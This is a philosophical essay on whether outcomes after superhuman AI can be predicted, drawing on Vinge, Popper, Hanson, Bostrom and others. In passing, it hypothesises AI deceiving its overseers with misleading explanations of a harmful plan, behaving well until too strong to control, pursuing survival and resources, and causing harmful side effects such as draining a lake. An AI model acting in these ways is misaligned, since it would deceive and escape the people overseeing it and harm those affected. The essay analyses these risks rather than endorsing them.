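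Vinge's essay treats at least one trend as reliable until superhuman minds arrive, and anyone who uses the essay to support the incomprehensibility argument is committed to that view. The essay therefore doesn't support premise 5, that long-range planning is futile, for plans whose benefits come before then. In 1993, someone who thought superhuman minds were unlikely to arrive by 2025 could reasonably have planned a power station to run from 1995 to 2025.

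### Three meanings of "unknowable"

Vinge and those who followed him used "unknowable" for at least three claims: that we cannot predict what superior minds will do, that we cannot predict what will result, and that we could not understand their reasons or inventions even if they told us. Vinge moved between these claims. In 1983 he wrote that the world would pass far beyond our understanding. In 2001 he wrote that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from us, which is mainly a claim about what superior minds will do.

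None of the three implies the others, as some everyday cases show.

| Case | Can the observer predict the acts? | Can the observer predict the result? | Would the observer understand an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice playing a strong chess program | No | Yes, the program wins | Often |
| A student watching a chemist try an untested mixture, step by announced step | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dog whose owner leaves for work each morning | Yes, he goes out | Yes, he comes back | No |

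A dog can predict that its owner will be home at six without understanding employment, much as a medieval ship's master could predict the tides from a table without knowing what caused them.

### The equal-mind argument

The main argument that we cannot predict what a superior mind will do uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Suppose a weaker player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position. That player could make the same moves and play as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the assumption that the player is weaker. So no weaker player can predict all of Deep Blue's moves. The same reasoning applies to any choice a superior mind makes, because anyone who could predict every one would be as capable as that mind.

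The reasoning is sound, but Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. An adult already knows the best moves in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could surprise her only by playing badly.

Arbital also says that people cannot predict the moves "without machine aid". A reader of the article objected that somebody could in principle work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get every move right. That is true, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Somebody who managed one position a second without a break would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play, and over a thousand years for a three-minute move. A second computer running the same program could do it in three minutes. So the equal-mind argument applies to what people can predict unaided in the time available. People with a copy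 of the mind could predict it exactly if they knew everything it would see, but they would be relying on the intelligence they were trying to predict.

The argument also covers choices rather than skill in carrying them out. Anybody can predict which way a sprinter will run.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the argument into a proof by contradiction. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even when we know its ultimate goals. The proof begins by supposing that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition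 must be false.

What this establishes depends on the words "precisely and consistently". To deny that someone can predict every decision is to say that there is at least one decision she will get wrong:

$$\neg\,\forall d\; \text{Predicts}(d) \iff \exists d\; \neg\,\text{Predicts}(d).$$

A forecaster who correctly predicted 999 of every 1,000 decisions would not disprove the claim. Yampolskiy accepts this, and writes that unpredictability does not rule out statistical predictions that beat chance. In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list the proof as not rigorous, question its definition of "superhuman", and ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

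The proof's definition is questionable because it treats smartness as a single quantity, so that anyone who can match a mind's decisions must be as smart as that mind. If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, a system could be far better than any person at most things and still make decisions in some area that an experienced person could predict every time. The proof also compares the system with individual people and does not address what a large team with good computers could do.

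Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a given output. The theorem is rigorous, but it applies to programs in general, including ones nobody would call intelligent, so it shows nothing specific about superior minds. Engineers can still predict the behaviour of many particular programs well enough to use them to fly aeroplanes.

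Even so, the errors that the proof allows can add up. Suppose someone predicts each decision correctly 99 per cent of the time, and her errors are independent. She has a 67 per cent chance of getting 40 decisions in a row right, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of getting a thousand in a row right. Someone who needs to know the exact course of events over a long period, such as a guard who has to anticipate a prisoner's every move, is therefore likely to fail even if she is an excellent forecaster, though someone who needs to predict only the end result may still succeed.

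### From acts to results

The strongest form of Vinge's view, as stated in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, is that you would have to be as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its next chess move, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it often would.

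Arbital uses a chess example to show that you can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You then have the same expectations about both players' moves on each turn, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and could reasonably hope to beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought was poor, it probably is poor, but if Deep Blue makes one, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you thought.

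So a forecaster can be nearly certain how the game will end even if she can only make an uninformed guess about the next move, because she knows the player's goal and knows that the player is good at achieving it. More generally, according to an entry on the forum LessWrong, if we could predict a superintelligence's goals, we could predict that it would probably achieve them, even without knowing how.

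Predicting an outcome from a mind's goal requires knowing that goal precisely. The rules of chess state the goal exactly, but we might know a superintelligence's goal only in a form such as "make the world better", to use Yampolskiy's example, and very different worlds would fit that description. Knowing the goals is also not enough when several superior minds have different ones. A spectator who knows that two equally strong chess programs both play to win still cannot say which will.

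Chess is also unusual in that nobody minds how the winner wins. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Outside a game there may be no such assurance, and the way a goal is reached is often part of the result. If a machine's owners ask it for cheap electricity and it drains a lake to produce it, a correct forecast of cheap electricity would have missed the harm to the people who lived by the lake. Yampolskiy observes that most of the paths to a desirable state have harmful side effects. The equal-mind argument seems to me to weaken forecasts of results most here, because wherever side effects matter, a forecaster needs to know something about acts as well as goals.

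### Whether we could understand if told

The claim that we could not understand a superior mind even with its help has the least formal support. Brcic and Yampolskiy list one version as unproven. In that version, no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system, and an explanation is treated as a kind of mathematical proof. They count another version as proven, but there comprehending a system means being able to produce correct proofs about it, and by that definition a system cannot comprehend itself either. Definitions this strict do not separate humans from superior minds in the way Vinge's argument requires.

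Some writers cite history as evidence. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage which says that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, although people in both centuries were biologically the same. That is a fair reason to expect inventions we cannot now imagine. If anything, though, it counts against the idea that we could not understand them, since a child born in the tenth century and raised in the twentieth would have learned to use a telephone like any other child.

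However, people might be able to follow a smarter mind's explanation of its decision and still be wrong about what it was doing. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that the only perfectly correct explanation of a machine's decision is the full record of the computation that produced it, and that people need something simpler because they cannot check that record. Many simpler explanations will fit the same decision, and a person who sees only the decision cannot tell which is true. A machine seeking approval for a harmful plan could choose the explanation that made the plan look harmless, and the more it knew about the person checking, the better it could choose.

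## The case that new knowledge cannot be predicted in principle

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot foresee their own discoveries, so they cannot foresee what those discoveries will change. The arguments from speed and from superior minds depend on something unusual about our own time or the near future, but Popper's applies however slowly knowledge grows and would have applied just as well in the Stone Age.

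Popper aimed the argument at "historicism", his name for the view that history follows laws from which we can work out where it is going. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps that Popper gave in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
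3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

The first three steps also apply to technology. McDonough illustrates them with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he could not know what later generations would learn about producing food. World population has since grown about eightfold.

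Step 3 goes too far as worded, because knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it. Popper himself says, in a passage that naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, that his argument rules out prediction only so far as the growth of knowledge affects the outcome, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. This leaves room for forecasting technology, because much technological change consists of spreading existing knowledge. The slow electrification of American factories, for example, relied largely on types of motor that engineers had developed before 1900.

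### Whether the second step is true by definition

Popper's short argument for step 2 was that if knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we will first learn tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof.

In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, David Gordon objects that the step holds only because of how Popper defines "future knowledge". He compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason is a truism, and it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition doesn't show that people will one day know things we don't.

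Gordon is right about the logic, but he would bet that things nobody knows today will influence history, which is most of what Popper's argument requires. The evidence for that premise has to come from experience, and it will be stronger in some fields than in others. Unforeseen knowledge will probably matter a great deal to a drug company over the next thirty years and rather less to a water company.

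*The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012) gives a less trivial reason to accept step 2. Later science often depends on concepts that earlier people did not have, so they could not even ask the questions it answers. The ancients did not know that a sword contained carbon, and nobody could have told them without first teaching them some chemistry.

Rescher still accepts that someone can predict that a discovery will come, as long as they don't say what it will be. Predictions become less secure as they become more detailed. A person can be virtually certain that a tree is between 15 and 35 feet tall, but much less sure that it is 25. A doctor in 1900 could have predicted fairly safely that medicine would treat infections better by 1950, but not that one of the best drugs would come from a mould.

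Rescher uses an exchange about atomic bombs to show how badly even the best-qualified scientists forecast. When the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about such bombs, the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan answered that there was very probably no appreciable subatomic energy to tap. But Soddy was also a well-qualified scientist, and he forecast well. A planner at the time would have had difficulty knowing which of them to believe.

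### Why a predictor cannot predict itself

Popper later published a fuller proof in *The Open Universe* (1982). He argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict all its own future results by scientific methods, because it can complete the prediction only after the event.

A simplified version of the argument uses a computer that prints each answer as soon as it has one. Suppose it tries to predict the next answer it will print. The prediction is itself an answer, so the computer would print it first, and the answer it was meant to predict would no longer be next. Predicting the prediction would require an even earlier calculation, which would have the same problem, so the computer can never print its next answer in advance.

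The computer may still be able to predict some of its later answers. If its task is to add a million sevens one at a time, it can multiply instead and print the total long before the additions would finish. So the proof shows that there must be some results a predictor cannot predict, but not that these include most results or the important ones. That was enough for Popper, who was attacking the idea that science could in principle predict every event from within the world.

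The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books. He disagreed with Popper about free will but accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. His own reason was that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the information needed to calculate the universe's future. Neither limit depends on chance, and Takacs argues that even a fully deterministic agent cannot predict its own future states.

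### Outsiders and societies

Popper's proof concerns self-prediction and doesn't apply to an outside observer. A faster computer running the same program as a slower one could print the slower one's answers in advance. Similarly, a British engineer in 1870 could have safely predicted that Japanese engineers would learn to build steam locomotives, as they had by 1893. He would have been predicting the growth of Japanese knowledge, but it was knowledge he already had. Much of what a country learns in an ordinary year is already known elsewhere, so its planners can find out a good deal about its future by looking abroad.

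Popper applied his proof to groups as well as individuals, concluding that "no society can predict, scientifically, its own future states of knowledge" (quoted in Understanding Society, 2009). This extension seems right for the content of new knowledge, because humanity as a whole has nobody more advanced to ask. Each scientist is an outsider to all the others, but if a laboratory in Boston worked out in full what a laboratory in London was about to discover, the discovery would have happened in Boston.

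The argument that new knowledge cannot be predicted in principle does not cover features of science that an observer can measure without reproducing the discoveries. A statistician can forecast how many chemistry papers will appear next year from the number of chemists and how much they usually publish, without knowing what the papers will say. Her own forecast adds one document to the total, which makes no practical difference.

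### People who want to prove the forecast wrong

An outsider can still fail to predict a person's behaviour if that person has the same information and wants the prediction to be wrong. Scriven (1965) gives a proof in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. A predictor has some information about a chooser, who must pick one of several options. The chooser also has that information, has time to work out what follows from it, and cares more about defeating the prediction than about which option he gets. If the information implied that he would pick a certain option, he would see this and pick another. So the predictor can derive only a false prediction from the information, or none at all.

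Keeping the prediction secret does not help, because the chooser can derive it for himself. The predictor needs information that the chooser doesn't know she has. If he can't work out her prediction, he can choose at random, and with $n$ options her chance of being right falls to $1/n$.

Scriven's result matters most in competition. An army that expects the enemy to predict its next weapon has a reason to build a different one. But most inventors do not choose their projects to prove a forecaster wrong, so Scriven's condition is often not met. Publishing a forecast can also make it false when nobody is trying to defy it. McDonough suggests that capitalists learned from Marx's warnings how to avoid the revolution he had predicted.

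Scriven argues that the chooser can defeat statistical predictions as well. If the predictor says the chooser will pick from the first half of the list 70 per cent of the time, the chooser can do so 30 per cent of the time instead. One person can do this alone, but thousands of inventors would have to act together to defeat a forecast of the number of patents granted next year.

### MacIntyre's wheel

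The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) and gave it its best-known example. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody else is going to. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires already having the concept.

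The example works because the speaker describes the wheel fully. If he had predicted only that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, he would have been right but would have invented nothing. Even his full description would not have given him a cart, because making a wheel that turns smoothly on an axle without coming off also takes tools and practice. The argument therefore rules out predicting an idea before anyone has had it, but not predicting that people will eventually build something they can already describe.

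MacIntyre gave three other sources of unpredictability. People cannot predict choices they have not yet made. They also try to outguess one another, often without agreeing on what game they are playing. And trivial accidents can have large effects, as when a general catches a cold before a battle. All three make the consequences of a technology hard to foresee, even when everyone knows how it works. *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021), a post about a lecture he gave on the subject in 1972, lists the Battle of Gettysburg among its topics.

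### Deutsch and probabilities

The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper closely, denies that forecasters can get around this argument by giving probabilities instead. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can yet know. As Zender quotes him, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens.

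Deutsch contrasts the future of civilisation with Russian roulette, where a player knows the odds that the gun will fire because he knows how a revolver works. For civilisation, we do not even have a list of the possible outcomes. People in 1900, for example, could not judge how likely the internet was because they had never thought of it.

A *Times Higher Education* review of *The Beginning of Infinity* describes prophecy as resting on an inability to imagine future knowledge. A standard example, which Zender also gives, is the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that scientists had discovered all the more important fundamental laws of physics. Quantum theory began six years later. Michelson was wrong about the rate of fundamental discovery as much as its content, so a forecaster who predicts only a rate can fail just as badly.

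But Deutsch's claim about probabilities is too strong if it covers all new knowledge. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Each trial's result is new knowledge, yet companies reasonably use the overall rate to decide how many drugs to test. They can do so because they can state the two possible outcomes beforehand. Rescher distinguishes choosing among alternatives that people can already specify from enlarging the range of alternatives, and holds that science characteristically enlarges the range. Probabilities are much easier to justify when people can already specify the alternatives.

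A forecaster can reserve some probability for outcomes nobody has thought of, but she can estimate how much only from the frequency of past surprises. Deutsch could reply that this frequency is not an explanation and gives no reason to expect surprises to continue at the same rate. That is true, but the medieval tide table was not an explanation either. It was reliable because the Moon's motion stayed regular, and a forecaster who relies on a rate of surprises needs some reason to think that the process producing them will be as steady.

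Popper's followers disagree about how far to take the ban on prophecy. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani says that Brett Hall, another follower of Popper, rejects the idea of "expected results" when a government tries out a policy. Masrani points out that Popper wanted people to learn from social reforms by comparing "the results obtained with the results expected", which a government cannot do if it expects nothing in particular.

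### The actuary

An insurance company needs to know how many of its customers will die next year, and it can usually estimate this well without knowing which ones. Suppose it has $N$ customers, each with a probability $p$ of dying, and the deaths are independent. The expected number of deaths is $Np$, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the actual number typically falls from it, is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)}.$$

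If each of 100,000 customers has a one per cent risk of dying, the company should expect 1,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 31. In 19 years out of 20, the actual number will be within about 62 of the forecast. Yet if the actuary has to name one customer who will die, she has a 99 per cent chance of being wrong.

So people who cannot predict individual cases may still be able to predict their total, and they may be able to predict the rate of invention without knowing what will be invented. MacIntyre accepted this. He thought people could rely on certain regularities, including that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely.

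But discoveries are harder to forecast than deaths. Major ones are rare. If they arrive independently at an average rate of one a decade, there is a 37 per cent chance of none in the next ten years and a 26 per cent chance of two or more, so even someone who knew the exact rate could predict little about the coming decade. Discoveries also aren't independent, because one often makes many others possible at once. Actuaries have the same problem in an epidemic. In 1918, influenza killed people of all ages together, and life expectancy in the United States fell by about twelve years.

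The rate can change too. An actuary in 1930 could not have allowed for antibiotics, which later lowered death rates. She could correct her tables as new figures came in, but a government deciding today how many power stations to build for 2060 will have fewer chances to revise its plan.

Each death counts equally in an actuary's total, but one discovery may matter more than ten thousand others. Someone could correctly forecast the number of patents and still miss the one that mattered most. Actuarial methods are probably better suited to forecasting falls in production costs, because many small improvements contribute to those falls.

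### A rocket on paper

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky described how to reach space more than half a century before anybody did it. In 1903 he published an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

$$\Delta v = v_e\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}.$$

Here $v_e$ is the speed at which the exhaust leaves the rocket, $m_0$ is the rocket's mass at the start and $m_1$ is its mass once the fuel has gone. Reaching a low orbit takes a gain in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. The equation then gives the mass that must leave the ground for every tonne that reaches orbit, including the empty rocket in that tonne.

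| Fuel | Exhaust speed (km/s, approx.) | Tonnes at launch per tonne in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 1 | 12,100 |
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 3 | 23 |
| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, modern engines | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, Tsiolkovsky's estimate | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Gunpowder was hopeless, and Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, although chemists had first liquefied hydrogen only five years earlier. His estimate of the exhaust speed was too high, but the method was sound. (Deriving capabilities from known physics in this way is a general method of forecasting.)

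By MacIntyre's reasoning, Tsiolkovsky invented the space rocket when he described it. That is true in one sense, because the central idea was his and he could not have predicted it before he had it. But nobody flew a liquid-fuelled rocket until 1926, and the first satellite, Sputnik, did not reach orbit until 1957. In the 54 years between his paper and Sputnik, a reader could have predicted a capability that nobody yet had.

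The reader could not have learned from the equation when spaceflight would come, because it contains no dates and does not show that engineers would ever build good enough pumps and engines. Tsiolkovsky set his novel *Beyond the Planet Earth*, about a first voyage into space, in 2017, though a novelist's choice of year is not a forecast. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik sixty years before that date.

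No one could have used the equation to predict who would pay for spaceflight, either. Soviet engineers designed the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and it was powerful enough to reach orbit partly because the planned warhead was so heavy. No one could have forecast this in 1903, because nuclear fission was not discovered until 1938. Tsiolkovsky also did not foresee how people would mostly use space. He hoped that humanity would settle there, but most spacecraft today carry no people and send or collect information. Satellite navigation, for example, relies on atomic clocks, and physicists built the first one in 1949, fourteen years after he died.

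## The case that partial foresight is possible

Defenders of partial foresight think forecasters can usually foresee some things and not others, as Tsiolkovsky's readers could, and that superhuman minds would make foresight harder but not impossible. Several of them made this argument to Vinge in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea closely. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list.

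Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, separated three claims that Vinge's term "singularity" combined: that progress will become extremely fast ("Verticality"), that minds far above the human level will appear ("Superintelligence"), and that nobody can know what comes afterwards ("Unpredictability"). Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom doubted the third even if the first two were true, and thought that including it in the definition had given people a mental block.

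He also pointed out that the third claim is a strong one, because it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, not just that we have little of it now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how their actions would affect the world after it. Someone who recommends building a superintelligence carefully, for example, is predicting that care will make a good result more likely.

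This means that nobody can consistently accept total scepticism and also campaign for safer or faster AI because of its long-run effects. It does not prove that Unpredictability is false, since a discouraging claim can still be true. Vinge was less sceptical. He replied to Hanson that if the transition turned out to be slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

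### Goldfish, insects and dodos

Vinge compared our understanding of superhuman minds with a goldfish's understanding of us. Hanson answered that this assumes a single scale of intelligence, on which no creature can understand anything far enough above it. The theory of computation instead draws a sharp line between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. Hanson put humans on the general side and goldfish on the other. A goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot grasp anything abstract, so we can infer little from its failure about creatures that can.

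Two months earlier, Hanson (1998) had argued in *Incomprehensible Minds* that people can already use concepts from computer science and psychology to imagine a "zoo of possible minds", and can ask which ones somebody would want to build and which would do best in competition. A sceptic has to believe that minds outside this zoo will appear before the world has built many of the ones inside it, and that the outside minds will be the important ones. Hanson expected foresight to fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities", as it does for any distant future. If he is right, it is still worth planning for the nearer years, and better analysis can extend foresight a little further.

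Hanson's reply works well against the claim that we could know nothing about a superior mind, but less well against the claim that we could not follow one in practice. A clerk working through a translation program by hand is also a general system, but he doesn't understand what he translates. Damien Sullivan, who agreed with Hanson, conceded that some ideas might have more parts than a human memory can hold.

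In the post that opens the selection by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney suggested that prediction might not require understanding. Insects have no concept of a human being, but butterflies avoid large animals that might catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches live off people very successfully. Their crude models of us are right about the few things they cover. People might likewise be able to predict simple aspects of what superhuman minds do without understanding their thoughts.

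But Finney's examples are mostly species that did well. The dodo, too, had a simple model of large animals: none of them were dangerous. That was correct on Mauritius until Dutch sailors landed in 1598, and the bird was extinct within about a century. Simple predictions that worked in the past are safe only while the other party keeps behaving the same way, and a much cleverer newcomer is likely to behave differently.

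### Nielsen's two hypotheses

Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, wanted predictions that would hold however intelligent machines became. He argued that Vinge's conclusion needs three hypotheses. The first is that machines will come to dominate every area in which human superiority has mattered. The second, the "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis", is that if this happens, we cannot make predictions beyond that point. The third, the "Defeatist Hypothesis", is that trying to predict is pointless because new technologies will make possible anything the laws of physics allow. He thought the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic.

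Against the Defeatist Hypothesis, Nielsen replied that even if everything physically possible will happen, we still have a great deal to find out about what is physically possible. His best example was a discovery from 1982, that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. A quantum particle can be in a combination of two basic states, 0 and 1, with weights $a$ and $b$. Suppose a machine copies the basic states correctly, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must act on each part of a combination separately, and its output is

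$$a|00\rangle + b|11\rangle.$$

But two genuine copies of the combination would be

$$(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle)(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle) = a^2|00\rangle + ab|01\rangle + ab|10\rangle + b^2|11\rangle.$$

These can match only if $ab = 0$, in which case the particle was not in a combination to begin with. Physicists had known everything this proof requires since the 1920s, but nobody noticed the result for more than fifty years. There may be many other limits that people could work out from physics they already know.

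Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are not attainable. Nielsen admitted that physical limits are not the most interesting thing to know about the future, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop.

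### What Vinge gave up

Vinge noticed that most people he talked to doubted that machines would ever reach the human level, whereas this group mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He told Hanson he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that it could not, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person, and it makes decisions using the results of vast unconscious processing, much as people rely on intuition now. We could then imagine the mind fairly well, though we could not check its hunches.

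He was willing to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. But he also made forecasts, and on 15 September he ranked several possible futures by likelihood. He considered an abrupt takeoff from networks of many small computers most likely. Second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage very complex software. Amplified human intelligence and a gentle merging of people and machines tied for third. This ranking assigns unequal probabilities to different futures, which is what Nielsen and Bostrom meant by predictability.

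Vinge also listed signs to watch for. He would bet against a singularity if software remained deterministic engineering. If developers turned to less predictable, biological methods, the most powerful systems ten or fifteen years later might best be described in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the method soon spread through the field. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Vinge had called his remarks errant speculation, and one success does not show that he could predict reliably. Still, someone who could foresee nothing beyond the singularity would have had no idea which signs to look for before it.

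Hanson was mostly satisfied. He wrote that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally and that the new wording was hard to object to. He also granted that future technology might support radically different styles of thinking. He thought they still disagreed about timing. Hanson said most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be hard to imagine after another billion years of progress, but Vinge expected comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman minds. Hanson wanted an argument for that speed, and nine days later he gave up on getting one. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans.

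The complaint was fair. "Qualitatively less understandable" is easy to defend because it rules out so little, and it doesn't support the claim that planning is futile. But Vinge did not abandon the stronger view. In a 2008 interview that Orban later published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said he was more convinced than most people that we can't see beyond the event, and he brought up the goldfish again.

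### Predicting the winner

A weak chess player cannot predict a strong one's moves, by the equal-mind argument, but may still be able to predict the result. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, makes it possible to say how confidently. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. When A is 400 points ahead, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

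| Rating advantage | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Longer contests are easier to predict. If no games are drawn and each result is independent, a chess player rated 400 points below the opponent will win a nine-game match about once in 1,750 attempts. The forecaster doesn't need to know how to play chess, and the two players don't need to have played each other, because each rating comes from games against other people.

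Small advantages in skill can also produce large differences in results. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) is sceptical that machines will ever be vastly more intelligent than people, but it estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games. If we treat that as an expected score, it corresponds to a rating advantage of roughly 70 to 150 points.

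Ratings are hard to apply to a superintelligence because they summarise past results, which a new kind of mind doesn't have, and because most of life has no agreed score. The method is most useful as a warning. If people ever come into conflict with a mind that has repeatedly beaten them at the relevant tasks, they should expect to lose, and should take little reassurance from being unable to imagine how it could win.

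### Whose goals?

Expecting a superior mind to get what it wants helps us predict the future only if we know what it wants. In 1998 Bostrom thought people could know this in advance. He expected humans to create the first superintelligence, or even become it, so it would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and it would not later change the most fundamental ones. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was created. Some state of the world would best satisfy each of these values, and the world would settle into one of those states. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis".

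Even if one value did win out, Bostrom noted, we might know which one and still find it hard to work out which physical arrangement satisfied it best. If it were pleasure, we might be able to predict a universe full of bliss without having any idea what it would feel like to live there. He thought posthumans could be incomprehensible to us in that sense and still be fairly predictable.

The weakest part of the hypothesis is the phrase "unless they made a serious mistake". Many AI researchers now think that such a mistake would be easy to make and hard to detect, and Bostrom became one of the best-known advocates of this view. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses at length how difficult it would be to give a machine the goals its makers intend. He warned that a machine with other goals might behave well while it was weak and stop once it was too strong for its makers to control. If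 that is right, we can infer much less about the outcome from the makers' values.

He did keep the idea that such a machine would try to preserve its goals, and he found another basis for prediction. Some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so a forecaster might predict them without knowing the final goal. This gives some support to his 1998 prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, since nearly any ambitious project can use more matter and energy.

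But this depends on the machine pursuing goals consistently over long periods. Clemmensen (1998) had made a similar objection to a paper by Hanson that derived predictions about the post-singularity world from first principles. He thought it relied on "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it. Such predictions are only as good as their assumptions, and anyone making them should state those assumptions.

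### Many routes to one result

Forecasters may also be able to predict that people will achieve something without knowing how they will do it. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern argues that critics of a technology often find one step that looks too difficult and conclude that the technology will fail, but that engineers can usually replace the step, avoid it, or approach the goal another way. For example, proving that no machine would ever flap its wings like a bird would not have shown that people would never fly.

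If there are $n$ independent routes to a goal and each has a probability $p$ of working by a given date, the probability that at least one works is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If five independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, even though any given route will probably fail.

Gwern's main example is the Manhattan Project. A forecaster in 1942 could reasonably have expected an atomic bomb but would almost certainly have been wrong about how the Americans would make it. The project's leaders pursued several ways of enriching uranium and a separate route through plutonium. In 1944 they found that their original design for a plutonium bomb would not work and switched to another. The uranium methods turned out to work best in sequence, with each plant feeding partly enriched material to the next.

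The 67 per cent figure depends heavily on the five routes being independent, which is rare. If all five required the same preliminary step, the chance that at least one would succeed would be lower, even if each still had a 20 per cent chance overall.

| Chance that the shared step works | Chance of each route if it does | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 67% |
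| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, five routes are no better than one. Fusion power has had many competing designs since the 1950s, but nearly all of them have to keep extremely hot fuel together for long enough, and none had led to a commercial power station by 2025. Gwern recognises this problem when he compares two proposed ways of producing heavily edited human genomes. One probably depends on a single difficult procedure with stem cells, while the other, writing DNA from scratch, can use any of several chemical methods. He would bet on writing DNA from scratch, although the stem-cell approach had a considerable head start.

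Another problem is that an enthusiast can make almost any goal look inevitable by listing minor variations as separate routes. Ten routes with a 20 per cent chance each give an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and twenty give 99 per cent. Sceptics can make a goal look unlikely by dividing one route into many necessary steps.

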